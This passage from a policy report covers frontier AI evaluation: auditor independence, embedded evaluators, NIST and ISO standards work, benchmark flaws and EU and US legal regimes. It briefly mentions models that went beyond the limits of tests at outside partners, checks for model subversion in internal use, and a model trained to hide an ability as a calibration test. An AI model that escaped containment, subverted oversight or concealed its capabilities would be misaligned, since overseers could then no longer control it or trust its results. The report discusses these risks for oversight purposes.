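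The right to publish probably matters most to readers. Under OpenAI's published terms, testers may use their work for non-commercial research, but must get written approval before publishing it. Results from a model OpenAI has not released count as confidential. So testers who found a serious danger in a model OpenAI used only internally would need the company's permission to warn anyone. In one excerpt, confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets.

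OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and accuracy, and that METR, Apollo and Irregular have published reports after such a review. Readers of these reports can't tell what OpenAI asked the testers to remove. Brundage and colleagues propose letting a company correct factual errors at set points and having the auditor record the company's objections. Disputes about what to leave out would go to an arbitrator or a standards body.

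Developers and evaluators agree that payment should not depend on the result. That alone doesn't make a tester independent, because a tester who hopes for more work still has a reason to avoid offending the client. A common benchmark in other fields is that a client may threaten an auditor's independence if it provides more than 10 or 15 per cent of the auditor's fees. Brundage and colleagues accept that AI may need a higher limit, because there are few frontier developers and an auditor with five equal clients would get 20 per cent of its fees from each. At assurance level 3, they want someone other than the audited company to pay for the audit.

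Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that developers pay into a common fund, with the first money coming through the Frontier Model Forum. This would end each tester's direct dependence on one company. But if the Forum's members also chose the testers, a tester who displeased them could lose work from the whole industry.

### Accrediting auditors and overseeing them

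No accreditation scheme currently identifies who is competent to audit a frontier developer. ISO/IEC 42006 covers those who certify management systems, not those who test models. The Frontier Model Forum lists accreditation as future work. Brundage and colleagues propose a basic qualification in AI systems, audit methods and ethics, with additional ones in specialties such as biosecurity or information security. People without accreditation could do limited technical work under a lead auditor, which would allow university researchers to take part.

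Any such qualification should cover security. In August 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models had gone beyond the intended limits of tests at two of its outside partners. Some cyber tests lower a model's safeguards to measure its underlying ability, so a tester who gets this access must also be able to contain the model.

Many of the people with the right skills have worked for AI companies or own shares in them. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares directly in the company they audit and require everyone else on the team to disclose theirs. Recent employees could take on narrow technical tasks if a long waiting period would leave too few experts.

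Auditors also face legal risks. A company might sue over a critical report, and the damages could far exceed the auditor's fee, so auditors may avoid the riskiest systems. Researchers who test a model without an invitation can lose their accounts because their prompts look like misuse. The paper proposes a limited safe harbour, a legal protection for people who test in good faith and responsibly disclose what they find. The protection shouldn't be so broad that neither the developer nor the auditor is liable when an audit misses a harm.

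Brundage and colleagues also want an overseer to check the auditors, modeled on the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. It would be a non-profit able to pay more than government salaries, but governments would approve its standards. It could inspect audits, fine auditors and withdraw their accreditation. One way to inspect an audit is to give a second auditor the same access and see whether it reaches the same conclusion. Much of the overseer's board would come from outside both AI companies and audit firms, to limit the industry's influence.

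Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors under public oversight because governments struggle to keep enough specialists and to adapt quickly. But government institutes such as UK AISI already test models before release and don't depend on developers' fees. They could at least check a sample of private audits until a public overseer exists.

### When an audit becomes box-ticking

Audits may turn into paperwork. Once a company knows what an auditor checks, it can satisfy the checks without reducing the risk. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less useful once it is a target. A company required to have an incident plan, for instance, may write one that nobody has practised. Standards bodies also take years to revise their checks, while AI models change within months.

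Brundage and colleagues acknowledge the danger and note that financial auditors have struggled with it even after reforms. They propose keeping the goals of an audit stable and general but letting the methods change. Auditors would choose their own tests, follow up unexpected problems and look for new ways to break a safeguard instead of working through a fixed list. The overseer would judge whether an audit met its goals.

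This reply deals well with outdated checklists, but flexible methods again leave room for self-serving choices. A company could look for an auditor who interprets the goals leniently, and an auditor could do less work and call it professional judgement. The paper recognises both risks and relies on the overseer to control them. Creating an overseer with legal powers could take years, and until then customers, investors, insurers and independent watchdogs would have to apply the pressure.

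A more basic problem is that auditors have few substantive rules to apply. Existing laws generally require companies to have a safety policy but set few requirements for its contents. If a company's policy is weak, for example because it sets a high limit for dangerous capability, a rigorous and independent auditor can still correctly report that the company followed it. Brundage and colleagues also propose that auditors judge practices against the best in the industry, but they acknowledge that no generally accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria exist yet.

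### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI committed to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work within a company instead of testing a finished model for a few weeks. In November, OpenAI engaged outside assessors, including Apollo Research.

Continuing access suits Apollo's task. Apollo will assess, among other claims, the claim that models have not attempted subversion in internal use. A tester can't check this in the week before a release, because it requires logs from months of work inside the company and some assurance that the logs are complete. An embedded evaluator could also look at training while the developer still has time to change it.

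The higher assurance levels include continuous presence, but it doesn't by itself raise an audit to level 3. The evaluator would also need full access to every model, authority to examine any decision and payment from a source other than the company. Evaluators who work alongside the company's staff may also become reluctant to criticise people they see every day. Financial auditors limit this risk with rules on moving between an audit firm and its clients.

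The value of these commitments will depend largely on their terms. If the company must approve what an embedded evaluator publishes and can dismiss them at any time, the evaluator has little more independence than an employee. A standard could require a fixed term, a right to publish at least the conclusion and any limits on access, and a named outside body that the evaluator can go to with a serious concern.

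## How standards are written and kept current

Most of the rules that evaluators need, such as the number of runs in a hacking test or the terms for embedded evaluators, exist only as proposals. A proposal usually takes years to become an international standard, and an AI test can become obsolete sooner. NIST's draft on testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) shows how the process works and how long it takes.

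### From a NIST outline to an international vote

NIST launched its Zero Drafts pilot in March 2025 because, it says, people kept asking for AI standards to be written quickly and for a wider range of experts to help write them. Those requests are hard to combine. A zero draft is a thorough text that NIST prepares, with comments from anyone who sends them, before a standards committee starts work. From four proposed topics, NIST chose testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) and public documentation of models and datasets. Dunietz's *AI Standards Zero Drafts* lists emails, listening sessions run by outside groups, and NIST's AI consortium among the sources of input.

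NIST plans to send the TEVV draft to INCITS/AI, the private-sector-led committee that represents the United States in SC 42. INCITS/AI may then propose it to SC 42 as a new project. If SC 42 accepts, experts from its member countries can rewrite the text. NIST does not expect to maintain the document and will have no more influence over it than a typical contributor.

The ballot times below come from the general rules of ISO and IEC, and committees can vary some of them:

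| Stage | Who writes | Who decides | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outline | NIST | NIST, after public comment | Comments due by 12 September 2025 |
| Zero draft | NIST | NIST, after further comment | Not released by 30 July 2026 |
| US proposal | INCITS/AI | Members of INCITS/AI | Depends on the committee |
| New project | The proposing country | National bodies in SC 42 | Usually a 12-week ballot |
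| Working draft | Experts whom national bodies appoint | The experts, by consensus | Often a year or more |
| Committee draft | The same experts | National bodies, which send comments | Usually 8 weeks or more |
| Draft international standard | The same experts | National bodies, by vote | Usually 12 weeks |
| Final draft | The same experts | National bodies, by vote | Usually 8 weeks, sometimes skipped |

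Each country has one vote. A draft international standard passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members' votes are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. If 30 participating countries vote and 9 object, the draft fails even though 70 per cent support it. A minority can therefore block a text, which gives drafters a reason to leave out disputed details.

The TEVV document has not yet reached any of these votes. NIST's project page still listed it as an outline on 30 July 2026, more than ten months after comments closed, and NIST does not appear to have released a full draft since. The documentation draft, the pilot's first, came out in July 2026, according to ANSI's *NIST seeks public comments on initial zero draft for AI documentation* (2026).

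ISO projects usually have 18 to 36 months to go from approval to publication. If INCITS/AI received the TEVV draft in January 2027, SC 42 approved a project that summer and the work took two years, the standard would appear in mid-2029, more than four years after the pilot began. NIST hopes that a well-developed draft will shorten the committee's work, but nobody can test that until a zero draft has gone through the process.

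### Progress on ISO/IEC 42119

SC 42 is already writing its own series on testing AI, ISO/IEC 42119. The parts closest to safety evaluation are at very different stages:

| Part | Subject | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Overview of testing AI systems | Published in November 2025 |
| 3 | Verification and validation analysis | In the publication stage in June 2026 |
| 7 | Red teaming | Registered in April 2025; still an early work item in late August 2026 |
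| 8 | Quality of text-based generative AI | Begun in September 2025; a working group had prepared a draft by June 2026 |

Part 2 applies the existing software testing series ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119 to AI. It was published about six months after the last draft listed by iTeh Standards, which dates from May 2025. Parts 2, 7 and 8 are technical specifications, which ISO and IEC use for subjects that are still developing. They need fewer ballots than a full international standard, and committees normally review them within three years instead of five.

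A joint group from SC 42 and SC 7, the software engineering subcommittee, is responsible for both later parts, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN. ISO's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 7* describes technology-independent guidance for planning and running red-teaming assessments.

ISO describes Part 8 as covering systems that take a written prompt and return written text, with guidance on red teaming, interpreting results and documentation. Singapore proposed it to make results easier to reproduce and compare, according to Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts*. Tao (2026) reported in *Singapore proposes global standard to test generative AI systems to build trust* that more than 35 national bodies and 250 experts would discuss it at a meeting in April. This scope is practical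 for a committee that has to reach agreement, but it would largely exclude an agent that browses the web and runs code.

### A general framework or separate guidance

NIST's outline describes a framework that any organisation could use for any AI system. It would define terms, explain when to use testing and when to use another method, and help organisations turn an objective into something they can measure. For example, a company that wants to know whether its AI system is secure would learn little by testing only the model, because an attacker could also get in through the servers around it. An appendix would list common methods without prescribing any.

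The Frontier Model Forum (2025) welcomed the outline but asked for an appendix on advanced general-purpose AI. It compares such a model with a program that diagnoses pneumonia from X-rays. The program gives one kind of answer about one kind of image, so a tester can specify in advance what it should do and how it might fail. Nobody can do this for a model that writes software, explains virology and plans trips. The Forum wants the appendix to cover practices that matter less for narrow systems, such as detailed threat models, attack simulations and tests of safeguards against attackers.

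It also asks NIST to distinguish tests of a model from tests of a finished product, to say when testers need specialists such as virologists, and to explain marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds beyond what people can already do with other tools. Suppose 10 per cent of novices succeed at a task with an internet search, 14 per cent with last year's models and 15 per cent with a new one. The new model raises the success rate by five percentage points compared with an internet search, but by only one compared with last year's models. Guidance on marginal risk would have to specify which comparison supports which decision.

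NIST's approach has the advantage of lasting. Advice to define an objective before choosing a test will still be sound in 2030, and it applies as well to a hospital as to an AI laboratory. The drawback is that two testers can follow the framework and produce results that nobody can compare. The Forum's appendix would give testers of dangerous capabilities more help, but it would need frequent revision, and someone would have to decide which models count as advanced. The Forum also recommends its own technical reports as a source, so the appendix could turn Forum members' current practices into an international norm.

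The two sides disagree less than they appear to, since the Forum isn't asking NIST to prescribe particular benchmarks either. One way to reconcile them is to keep the framework in the international standard and put specific methods in separate documents that NIST can revise more quickly. NIST already does this partly. Its guidance on benchmarks and its draft on uplift studies, which it released for comment on 24 November 2026, are both outside the zero-draft process.

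### Tests that wear out before a standard is ready

FrontierMath Tier 4 is Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematics problems. When it launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of the original 50 problems. QbitAI, a Chinese technology outlet, reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 per cent and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated 14 months after its launch. By then, the red-teaming part of ISO/IEC 42119 had been a registered project for more than 14 months.

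The two scores come from different versions of the test. In June 2026 Epoch AI addressed errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems and released a corrected set with 43 Tier 4 problems. The corrections explain little of the rise. Even if errors had made 42 per cent of the original Tier 4 problems impossible to get right, the best early model would have solved only about 9 per cent of the others.

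SWE-bench Verified gives a model 500 real software faults to repair and runs automatic tests on each repair. Developers had used it to compare models for about 18 months when OpenAI published an audit of the benchmark in February 2026. The audit found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems and that many of the tests rejected correct repairs. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI wanted to retire the benchmark.

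OpenAI had examined 138 problems, or 27.6 per cent of the set, and found such flaws in at least 59.4 per cent of them. That rate can't be applied to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems that models often failed, which is where tests that reject good answers are most likely to turn up. The audit establishes a minimum of about 82 faulty problems in 500, or 16 per cent. It wasn't designed to find tests so weak that they accept a bad repair, because models would usually pass those problems.

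If those 82 tests rejected every honest solution, a perfect programmer would score about 84 per cent. A model that scored well above that might have remembered the expected repair from its training data, so a higher score can be a warning sign on a faulty benchmark. Newer benchmarks don't remove the problem. In 2026, OpenAI also found flawed tests in SWE-bench Pro, a harder set.

### Rules for versions, corrections and retirement

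These cases suggest some rules that a standard could set for any benchmark, whatever it measures:

- **Number every version.** A tester should report the version with the score, and nobody should draw a trend line across two versions unless several models have taken both.
- **Audit a random sample as well as the failures.** Checking the problems that models fail is an efficient way to find faults, but only a random sample shows how common faults are in the whole set. The owner should repeat the audit at fixed intervals.
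- **Publish corrections and rescore old results.** If the owner finds that a test rejects correct answers, it should list the faulty problems, recalculate earlier scores where the records allow, and mark the scores it can't recalculate.
- **Decide in advance when to retire a test.** Possible triggers are top scores too close to the ceiling to separate models, proof that models have trained on the answers, or more than a stated share of faulty problems.

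A benchmark's owner should retire it from specific uses rather than altogether, because a saturated benchmark may still have some value. The owner could withdraw it from comparisons of the best models but keep it for screening weak ones, as long as its answer key is correct.

A standard that names particular benchmarks would need another round of votes whenever one stopped being useful. It could instead refer to a register of current tests and specify who may change it. ISO does something similar with country codes, which a maintenance agency updates without waiting for a new edition of the standard. An agency maintaining a register of AI tests would need the power to suspend a faulty benchmark within days. Publishing a reason for each change would let outsiders challenge it.

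### Blind testing at NIST

NIST's AI Technology Evaluation programme (AITE), which launched in July 2026, deals with contamination by keeping its test data away from developers. Data providers supply a dataset that others can't obtain and a task to perform on it, and model providers submit models, which NIST tests with the same data and measures (NIST, 2026). The programme began with three tests and results from one model, and NIST plans to expand it in four phases to hundreds of tasks.

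NIST's *AITE Overview* gives the details of the first three tests, all of which ask models to interpret images:

| Subject | Trials | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Control of quantum dots, tiny semiconductor devices | 641 | Mean squared error |
| Checking variants in the human genome | 10,000 | Average error rate |
| Recognising public safety events | 3,000 | Detection cost function |

None of these tests a dangerous capability, but the same arrangement could work for one that does. NIST publishes the results of every system submitted and names the organisation that submitted it. A developer that takes part therefore can't publish only its good scores, as it could if it hired several testers. The programme is voluntary, so a developer can still choose not to take part.

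Withholding the data doesn't make a test free of judgement. A detection cost function combines missed events and false alarms into one figure, usually in this form:

cost = *C*ₘ × *P*ₘ × *q* + *C*ₐ × *P*ₐ × (1 − *q*)

Here *P*ₘ is the share of events that the system misses, *P*ₐ is the share of ordinary images that it wrongly flags, *q* is the share of images that contain events, and *C*ₘ and *C*ₐ are the weights given to misses and false alarms. Suppose events appear in 1 per cent of images. System A misses 10 per cent of them and wrongly flags 5 per cent of ordinary images, while system B misses 20 per cent and wrongly flags 1 per cent. If a miss has a weight of 100 and a false alarm a weight of 1, A has the lower weighted error, 0.15 against 0.21. If the weight of a miss falls to 10, B has the lower weighted error, 0.03 against 0.06. If the tester publishes the weights, outsiders can examine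 a choice like this even when the images stay secret.

Developers can't examine the questions and answers in a blind test. OpenAI could audit SWE-bench Verified because its problems and tests were public. If a blind test rejected correct answers, a developer would see only a low score and might never learn why. According to NIST's *FAQs*, the programme protects data and models as controlled unclassified information, a US category for sensitive government material that isn't secret. This encourages people to submit them, but it also means that mainly NIST and the data provider can find mistakes.

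A standard for blind tests could reduce this drawback without exposing the whole set. It could require testers to publish a few example questions, have specialists who did not write the questions audit the set confidentially, and publish each set once newer questions have replaced it. Publication would come too late to correct a decision that relied on a faulty question, but it would show how careful the tester had been. Tests for biological weapons would need an exception, because some of their questions would still be dangerous to publish after they had been replaced.

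NIST also warns that a result isn't an endorsement, and that three tests are too few to predict how a model will perform on new data and tasks, even if the tests are kept secret.

### Three objections to setting standards now

Some researchers think the science is too immature to standardise. In WUSF's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, says that people haven't worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively, and that evaluating more complex systems adds further sources of variation. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, says it is very difficult to ensure that results apply much beyond the settings of the test. If a committee chose one method now, testers might keep using it for years because it was official.

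This is a good argument against requiring a single propensity test or a permanent pass mark. It is much weaker against rules on terms, version numbers and reporting, which don't depend on knowing the best method and would help researchers find it. Waiting would also leave outside evaluators without uniform rules, and WUSF reports that this exposes them to a power imbalance and possible conflicts of interest with the companies they assess.

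Another worry is that large companies will write the rules to suit themselves. They can afford to send experts to meetings for years, and a country's vote may follow the advice of a committee where they are active. A company could support a requirement that only large companies can afford to meet, or oppose a test on which its own models do badly. Small firms also have to pay to read the finished standard. ISO charges 159 Swiss francs for the 34-page ISO/IEC 42119-2.

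Supporters of the process reply that no company has a vote in SC 42, that the largest developers have knowledge the committee needs, and that NIST's open comment rounds let people contribute who would never join a committee. The last point is the most useful, because participants have much of their influence during drafting, long before the votes. But open comment rounds mostly attract people who have time to respond. Committees could also publish their reasons for rejecting comments, require drafters to declare who pays them, and fund independent researchers to attend.

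The last objection is that any fixed test gives developers a reason to train for it. Withholding the test data prevents them from memorising the answers, which PYMNTS describes as one of AITE's aims. But a developer that knows the subject and format can still collect thousands of similar questions. Training on these may produce a better model when the test measures a skill such as reading genome images, but for a safety test it could produce a model that refuses few requests beyond the kinds in the test.

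Evaluators can check whether a model has been tuned to a benchmark's style by adding a second set of questions from a different source. AILuminate's practice and hidden prompts come from the same pool, so comparing them wouldn't detect a model tuned to the style of the whole pool. If a chatbot gave violating answers to 2 per cent of prompts in the usual style but 15 per cent of prompts new writers had written on the same hazards, the evaluator would have good reason to suspect tuning. The new prompts might just be harder, so the evaluator would also need to try them on other chatbots.

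### Measuring whether a standard works

Standards bodies know how many documents they publish, but not whether those documents have any effect. *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development* (Lane, 2026), published by NIST in January 2026, proposes a way to find out. Lane, an economist, wrote it under an agreement with NIST, and it does not necessarily reflect the agency's views.

Lane starts with a theory of change, an account of how a standard is supposed to produce its benefits. It runs from inputs, such as experts' time, through the activity of drafting to an output, the published document. The standards body controls these steps but not the outcomes, chiefly whether people adopt the standard, or the final goals, such as faster innovation and trustworthy systems. Evaluators could estimate adoption from downloads, citations and surveys, or by checking whether published work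 follows the standard's rules. If adoption is low, they should find out whether the standard was too complex, too late or unknown.

The evaluator also needs a counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened without the standard. A simple comparison of before and after would give the standard credit for everything else that changed. One remedy is to compare the change among adopters with the change in a similar group that did not adopt:

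effect = (adopters after − adopters before) − (others after − others before)

Suppose a new reporting standard requires testers to state how many attempts an attacker had. Among developers that adopt it, the share of reports with this information rises from 30 to 70 per cent. Among the others it rises from 30 to 55 per cent, perhaps because customers have started asking for it. Subtracting the second increase from the first gives an estimated effect of 15 percentage points. This could still be too high, since developers that volunteer for a standard may already have been planning better reports.

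Lane acknowledges that a full evaluation can be expensive, and that there may be too few cases or too many other influences to reach a conclusion. Both problems are severe for frontier AI, which has only a handful of developers. Benefits may also arrive slowly. In agricultural research, the most common delay before an investment paid off was 11 to 20 years. Lane asks for evidence, but her report also says that consensus standards developed with their users "inevitably increase innovation" and trust, which is one of the claims an evaluation should test.

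A test-method standard is quicker to check than most standards, because one of its aims is to make different testers get similar results. NIST could give 20 teams the same model and randomly assign 10 to follow the standard while the other 10 use their normal procedures. If the standard works, the scores from the teams following it should be closer together than the others. Those 10 teams could still agree on a wrong answer, so the teams should also test a model with a known ability, such as one that researchers had trained to perform a harmless task and then to hide that ability.

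## How laws give standards force

A standard is not binding by itself, even if it brings testers into agreement. Developers follow it if a law, a customer or the risk of a lawsuit gives them a reason to.

### How a voluntary text acquires legal effect

A law can attach a *presumption of compliance* to a standard. The law sets a broad duty, such as keeping a sound quality system, and officials presume that a company has met that duty if it follows a named standard. A company may use another method, but it has to show that its method is good enough.

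Other laws refer to "best practice" or "the state of the art" without naming a document. Legislators don't have to amend such a law when methods improve, but companies and regulators may disagree about what counts as best practice. They can use a published standard as a starting point for deciding.

Legislators can also require outside audits, as the EU's Digital Services Act does every year for the largest online platforms. A standard can supply the criteria the auditor needs. Governments can also write a standard into the terms of their purchasing contracts, so that a supplier that ignores it loses the sale even though it breaks no law. Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, reported that CAISI has worked on ways of evaluating AI systems with the General Services Administration, which buys for US federal agencies.

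Liability applies after harm has happened. In a negligence case, a court asks whether the company took reasonable care, and common practice in the industry is evidence of what is reasonable but isn't conclusive. In a 1932 American case, two tugs lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court still found the tugs unseaworthy. An AI developer that tests its models as its competitors do could also lose a lawsuit if a court found that the whole industry was careless.

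### Harmonised standards and the AI Act

The EU relies heavily on the presumption of compliance. Its AI Act sets duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or controls a lift. The European Commission asked CEN-CENELEC to write standards on risk management, data quality, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. National standards bodies vote on the drafts. A finished standard creates a presumption of compliance only after the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal.

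The Commission wanted the standards by April 2025, but the first standard was cited only in late 2026. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), a law firm's December bulletin, identifies it as EN 18286:2026, which covers quality management. A provider that applies it is presumed to conform to Article 17 of the Act.

Article 17 requires a company that sells CV-screening software to have written procedures for matters such as design, testing, data management and incident reporting. If the company follows EN 18286, an inspector starts by assuming that these procedures are adequate. The presumption doesn't extend to whether the software picks good candidates or treats men and women alike, because a harmonised standard counts only for the duties it covers, and EN 18286, like ISO/IEC 42001, covers how an organisation works.

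The missing standards also delayed the law's duties. Those for standalone high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for AI built into regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices, from a year later. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* (2026), a legal briefing, explains that the lack of final guidance and harmonised standards made the first date unrealistic for many businesses. The dates have moved by sixteen and twelve months, to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026). If the other standards are late again, the Act lets the Commission write "common specifications" instead.

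Standards can also determine who checks a product. A company that makes a face recognition system may assess the system itself if it applies harmonised standards in full. Otherwise, an approved outside body must assess it. The company can't use standards to leave the high-risk category. The Commission's draft guidelines rule out doing so by combining harmonised standards with internal checks, an approach some manufacturers had hoped to use.

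Harmonised standards carry so much legal weight that it matters who writes them and whether outsiders can follow the work. On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission for more openness from the bodies that write the AI standards (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

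### What the Code of Practice requires of an evaluation

None of the ten subjects is a test of whether a general-purpose model can help someone make a weapon. Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers to evaluate the most capable of these models "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". Standards bodies have not yet written most of those protocols. Until a harmonised standard exists, a developer can rely on the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) or show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means.

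Independent experts drafted the Code, which is voluntary. In July 2025, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described the Code's safety chapter as the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test their models. CSET thought this minimum standard of practice might also influence what other countries expect.

Appendix 3 of the safety chapter requires evaluations to be scientifically and technically rigorous. It names three qualities, and each leaves questions open:

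| Quality | What the Code leaves undefined |
|---|---|
| Internal validity | The sample size, the acceptable margin of error and the treatment of cheating |
| External validity | Which participants, tasks and settings are realistic enough |
| Reproducibility | How close two results must be, and who must be able to repeat the test |

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the appendix also requires developers to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation methods, which should match both the abilities of likely misusers and the way people will use the model. A developer might therefore have to give the model more computing time, better tools or extra training. The Code doesn't specify how much of each is enough.

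A developer must also let qualified independent evaluators assess the model. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists exemptions for a developer that has already shown that the model is comparably safe, or that can't find suitable evaluators after reasonable efforts. A standard could narrow both exemptions by defining "comparably safe" and identifying who is qualified.

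Other organisations have tried to turn the appendix into working instructions. METR (2025) wrote a sample safety framework for developers, which commits them to the three qualities and to "appropriate safety margins" in terms almost as general as the Code's own. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) is more practical and includes advice on human uplift studies, but ignoring it does not in itself breach the Code.

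Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the duties behind the Code. It can request information, demand access to a model or order its recall, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. It can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission does not appear to have published a decision on whether a particular evaluation was rigorous enough, so developers have no precedents to follow.

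### State laws and the standards they use

American state laws rely mostly on standards that developers write for themselves. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks. The framework must describe how the developer incorporates national and international standards and the industry's agreed best practices, but the law doesn't specify which ones to use. The state's Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

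New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, as Mondaq reported in April. It follows much the same approach, and so does the law in Illinois, according to Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Two other California bills would add outside certification or regulate auditors:

| Measure | What the developer has to meet | Who writes it |
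|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Its own published framework, which must cover the topics in the law | The developer |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Its own published framework | The developer |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | A framework similar to those under SB 53 | Mainly the developer |
| SB 813 (California, 2025 version) | The rules of a private certifier | The certifier, which needs the state's approval |
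| AB 1405 (California, 2025 version) | No new standard, since the bill concerns auditors | Whoever wrote the law or standard that the audit applies |

Singer and colleagues trace the approach of SB 53 to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which recommended a policy of "trust but verify". Under this policy, companies design their own risk management because they have most of the expertise, while government bodies check the companies' claims. The Carnegie report argues that legislators who act before they have enough evidence may entrench rules that don't work, while those who wait for it may leave the public exposed to serious harm. Requiring companies to disclose how they manage risk produces evidence for better rules later.

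*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Singer and colleagues defend the law as a first step, but they agree that California needs to become better able to evaluate AI systems. They also say the state still has to decide, among other things, how detailed developers' frameworks should be. That choice may matter most for evaluations, because officials can do little with a promise to test "appropriately" but can verify whether a developer ran a specific test.

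The 2025 version of SB 813 would let private organisations set standards and certify developers under state supervision. Certification would give developers some protection in injury lawsuits. This system could produce detailed rules faster than a legislature can, but certifiers competing for clients might also make their rules easier to meet. The 2025 version of AB 1405 would have AI auditors enrol with the state and let people report auditors' misconduct. Enrolment would help customers identify auditors, but it wouldn't show that an auditor can recognise a poor biology test.

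A bipartisan draft federal bill from June 2026 would temporarily pre-empt certain state AI laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026).

### Federal agreements, a hidden framework and an accord

The US government mostly tests frontier models by agreement with their developers. In 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give access to new models to the US AI Safety Institute, which later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed similar agreements in May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations. Developers often give CAISI models with reduced safeguards, and the newer agreements also allow tests in classified settings.

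The agreements specify little about what happens after a test result. Transformer's July article *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that neither the companies nor the rest of the federal government has a legal duty to listen to CAISI. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic also did not provide for public transparency about the tests. In June, the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments, according to Transformer.

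By November the centre, now called CAISSI, had no permanent head, and its budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to two unnamed former officials cited in the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Critics fear that officials could alter or mute its findings, while others think closer ties to the president could bring it more prominence and money.

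Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, June 2026), created the classified hacking threshold and the 30-day access period described earlier. It limits the benchmarking to cyber capabilities and rules out using the benchmarking section to create a licensing or approval requirement for new models. The Congressional Research Service warns that the arrangement could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow or if the review is too short. The order gives no criteria for the "trusted partners" that receive models early, and the Federation of American Scientists proposes that NIST publish some.

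The order gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework with developers. The White House announced on 3 August that the framework was final, but it didn't release the text, the metrics or a start date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The text was still not public on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and no public version appears to have followed. Participating developers may know more, but outsiders can't tell what a model has to do to qualify for review or how well the tests measure that.

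A voluntary scheme can still put pressure on companies. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* (2026) suggests that participation may be close to mandatory in practice, because a developer that refuses risks damage to its reputation and closer national security scrutiny. The government also has other powers, including export controls. Transformer reports that the government used them to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models for a time, and that CAISI's tests seem to have had little influence on the decision. Anthropic therefore faced a severe legal consequence without a published standard it could have tried to meet.

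On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred term for AI. The signatories agreed to four layers of control:

- **Technical controls** to monitor models during training and use, including for biological and chemical threats, and to keep them from breaking into other systems.
- **An internal team** to check that the controls work.
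- **An external auditor or evaluator** to assess them independently.
- **A board committee** to receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

The accord is one page long, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). It names no common auditor or testing method, and the companies will meet regularly to set standards themselves, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains. By November the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies. In the opinion article *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) sees a loophole in the accord and asks who audits the auditors, which the accord doesn't specify. Her company sells AI audits, so she has an interest in the answer.

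More federal rules may follow. In October the president set up a Super Intelligence Force to report on AI within 120 days, or by about the start of February 2027. Its remit includes biosecurity and standards, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) reports that a Justice Department task force plans guidance on how to evaluate companies' compliance measures. If that guidance referred to a particular evaluation standard, companies would have a reason to follow the standard even without a new law.

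OpenAI wants Congress to go further and make CAISI testing mandatory before the most powerful models are released. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* observes that this would also favour large, well-funded companies. A mandatory test would need a published method even more than a voluntary one, because a developer that failed would want to know why.

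### One biological evaluation under each regime

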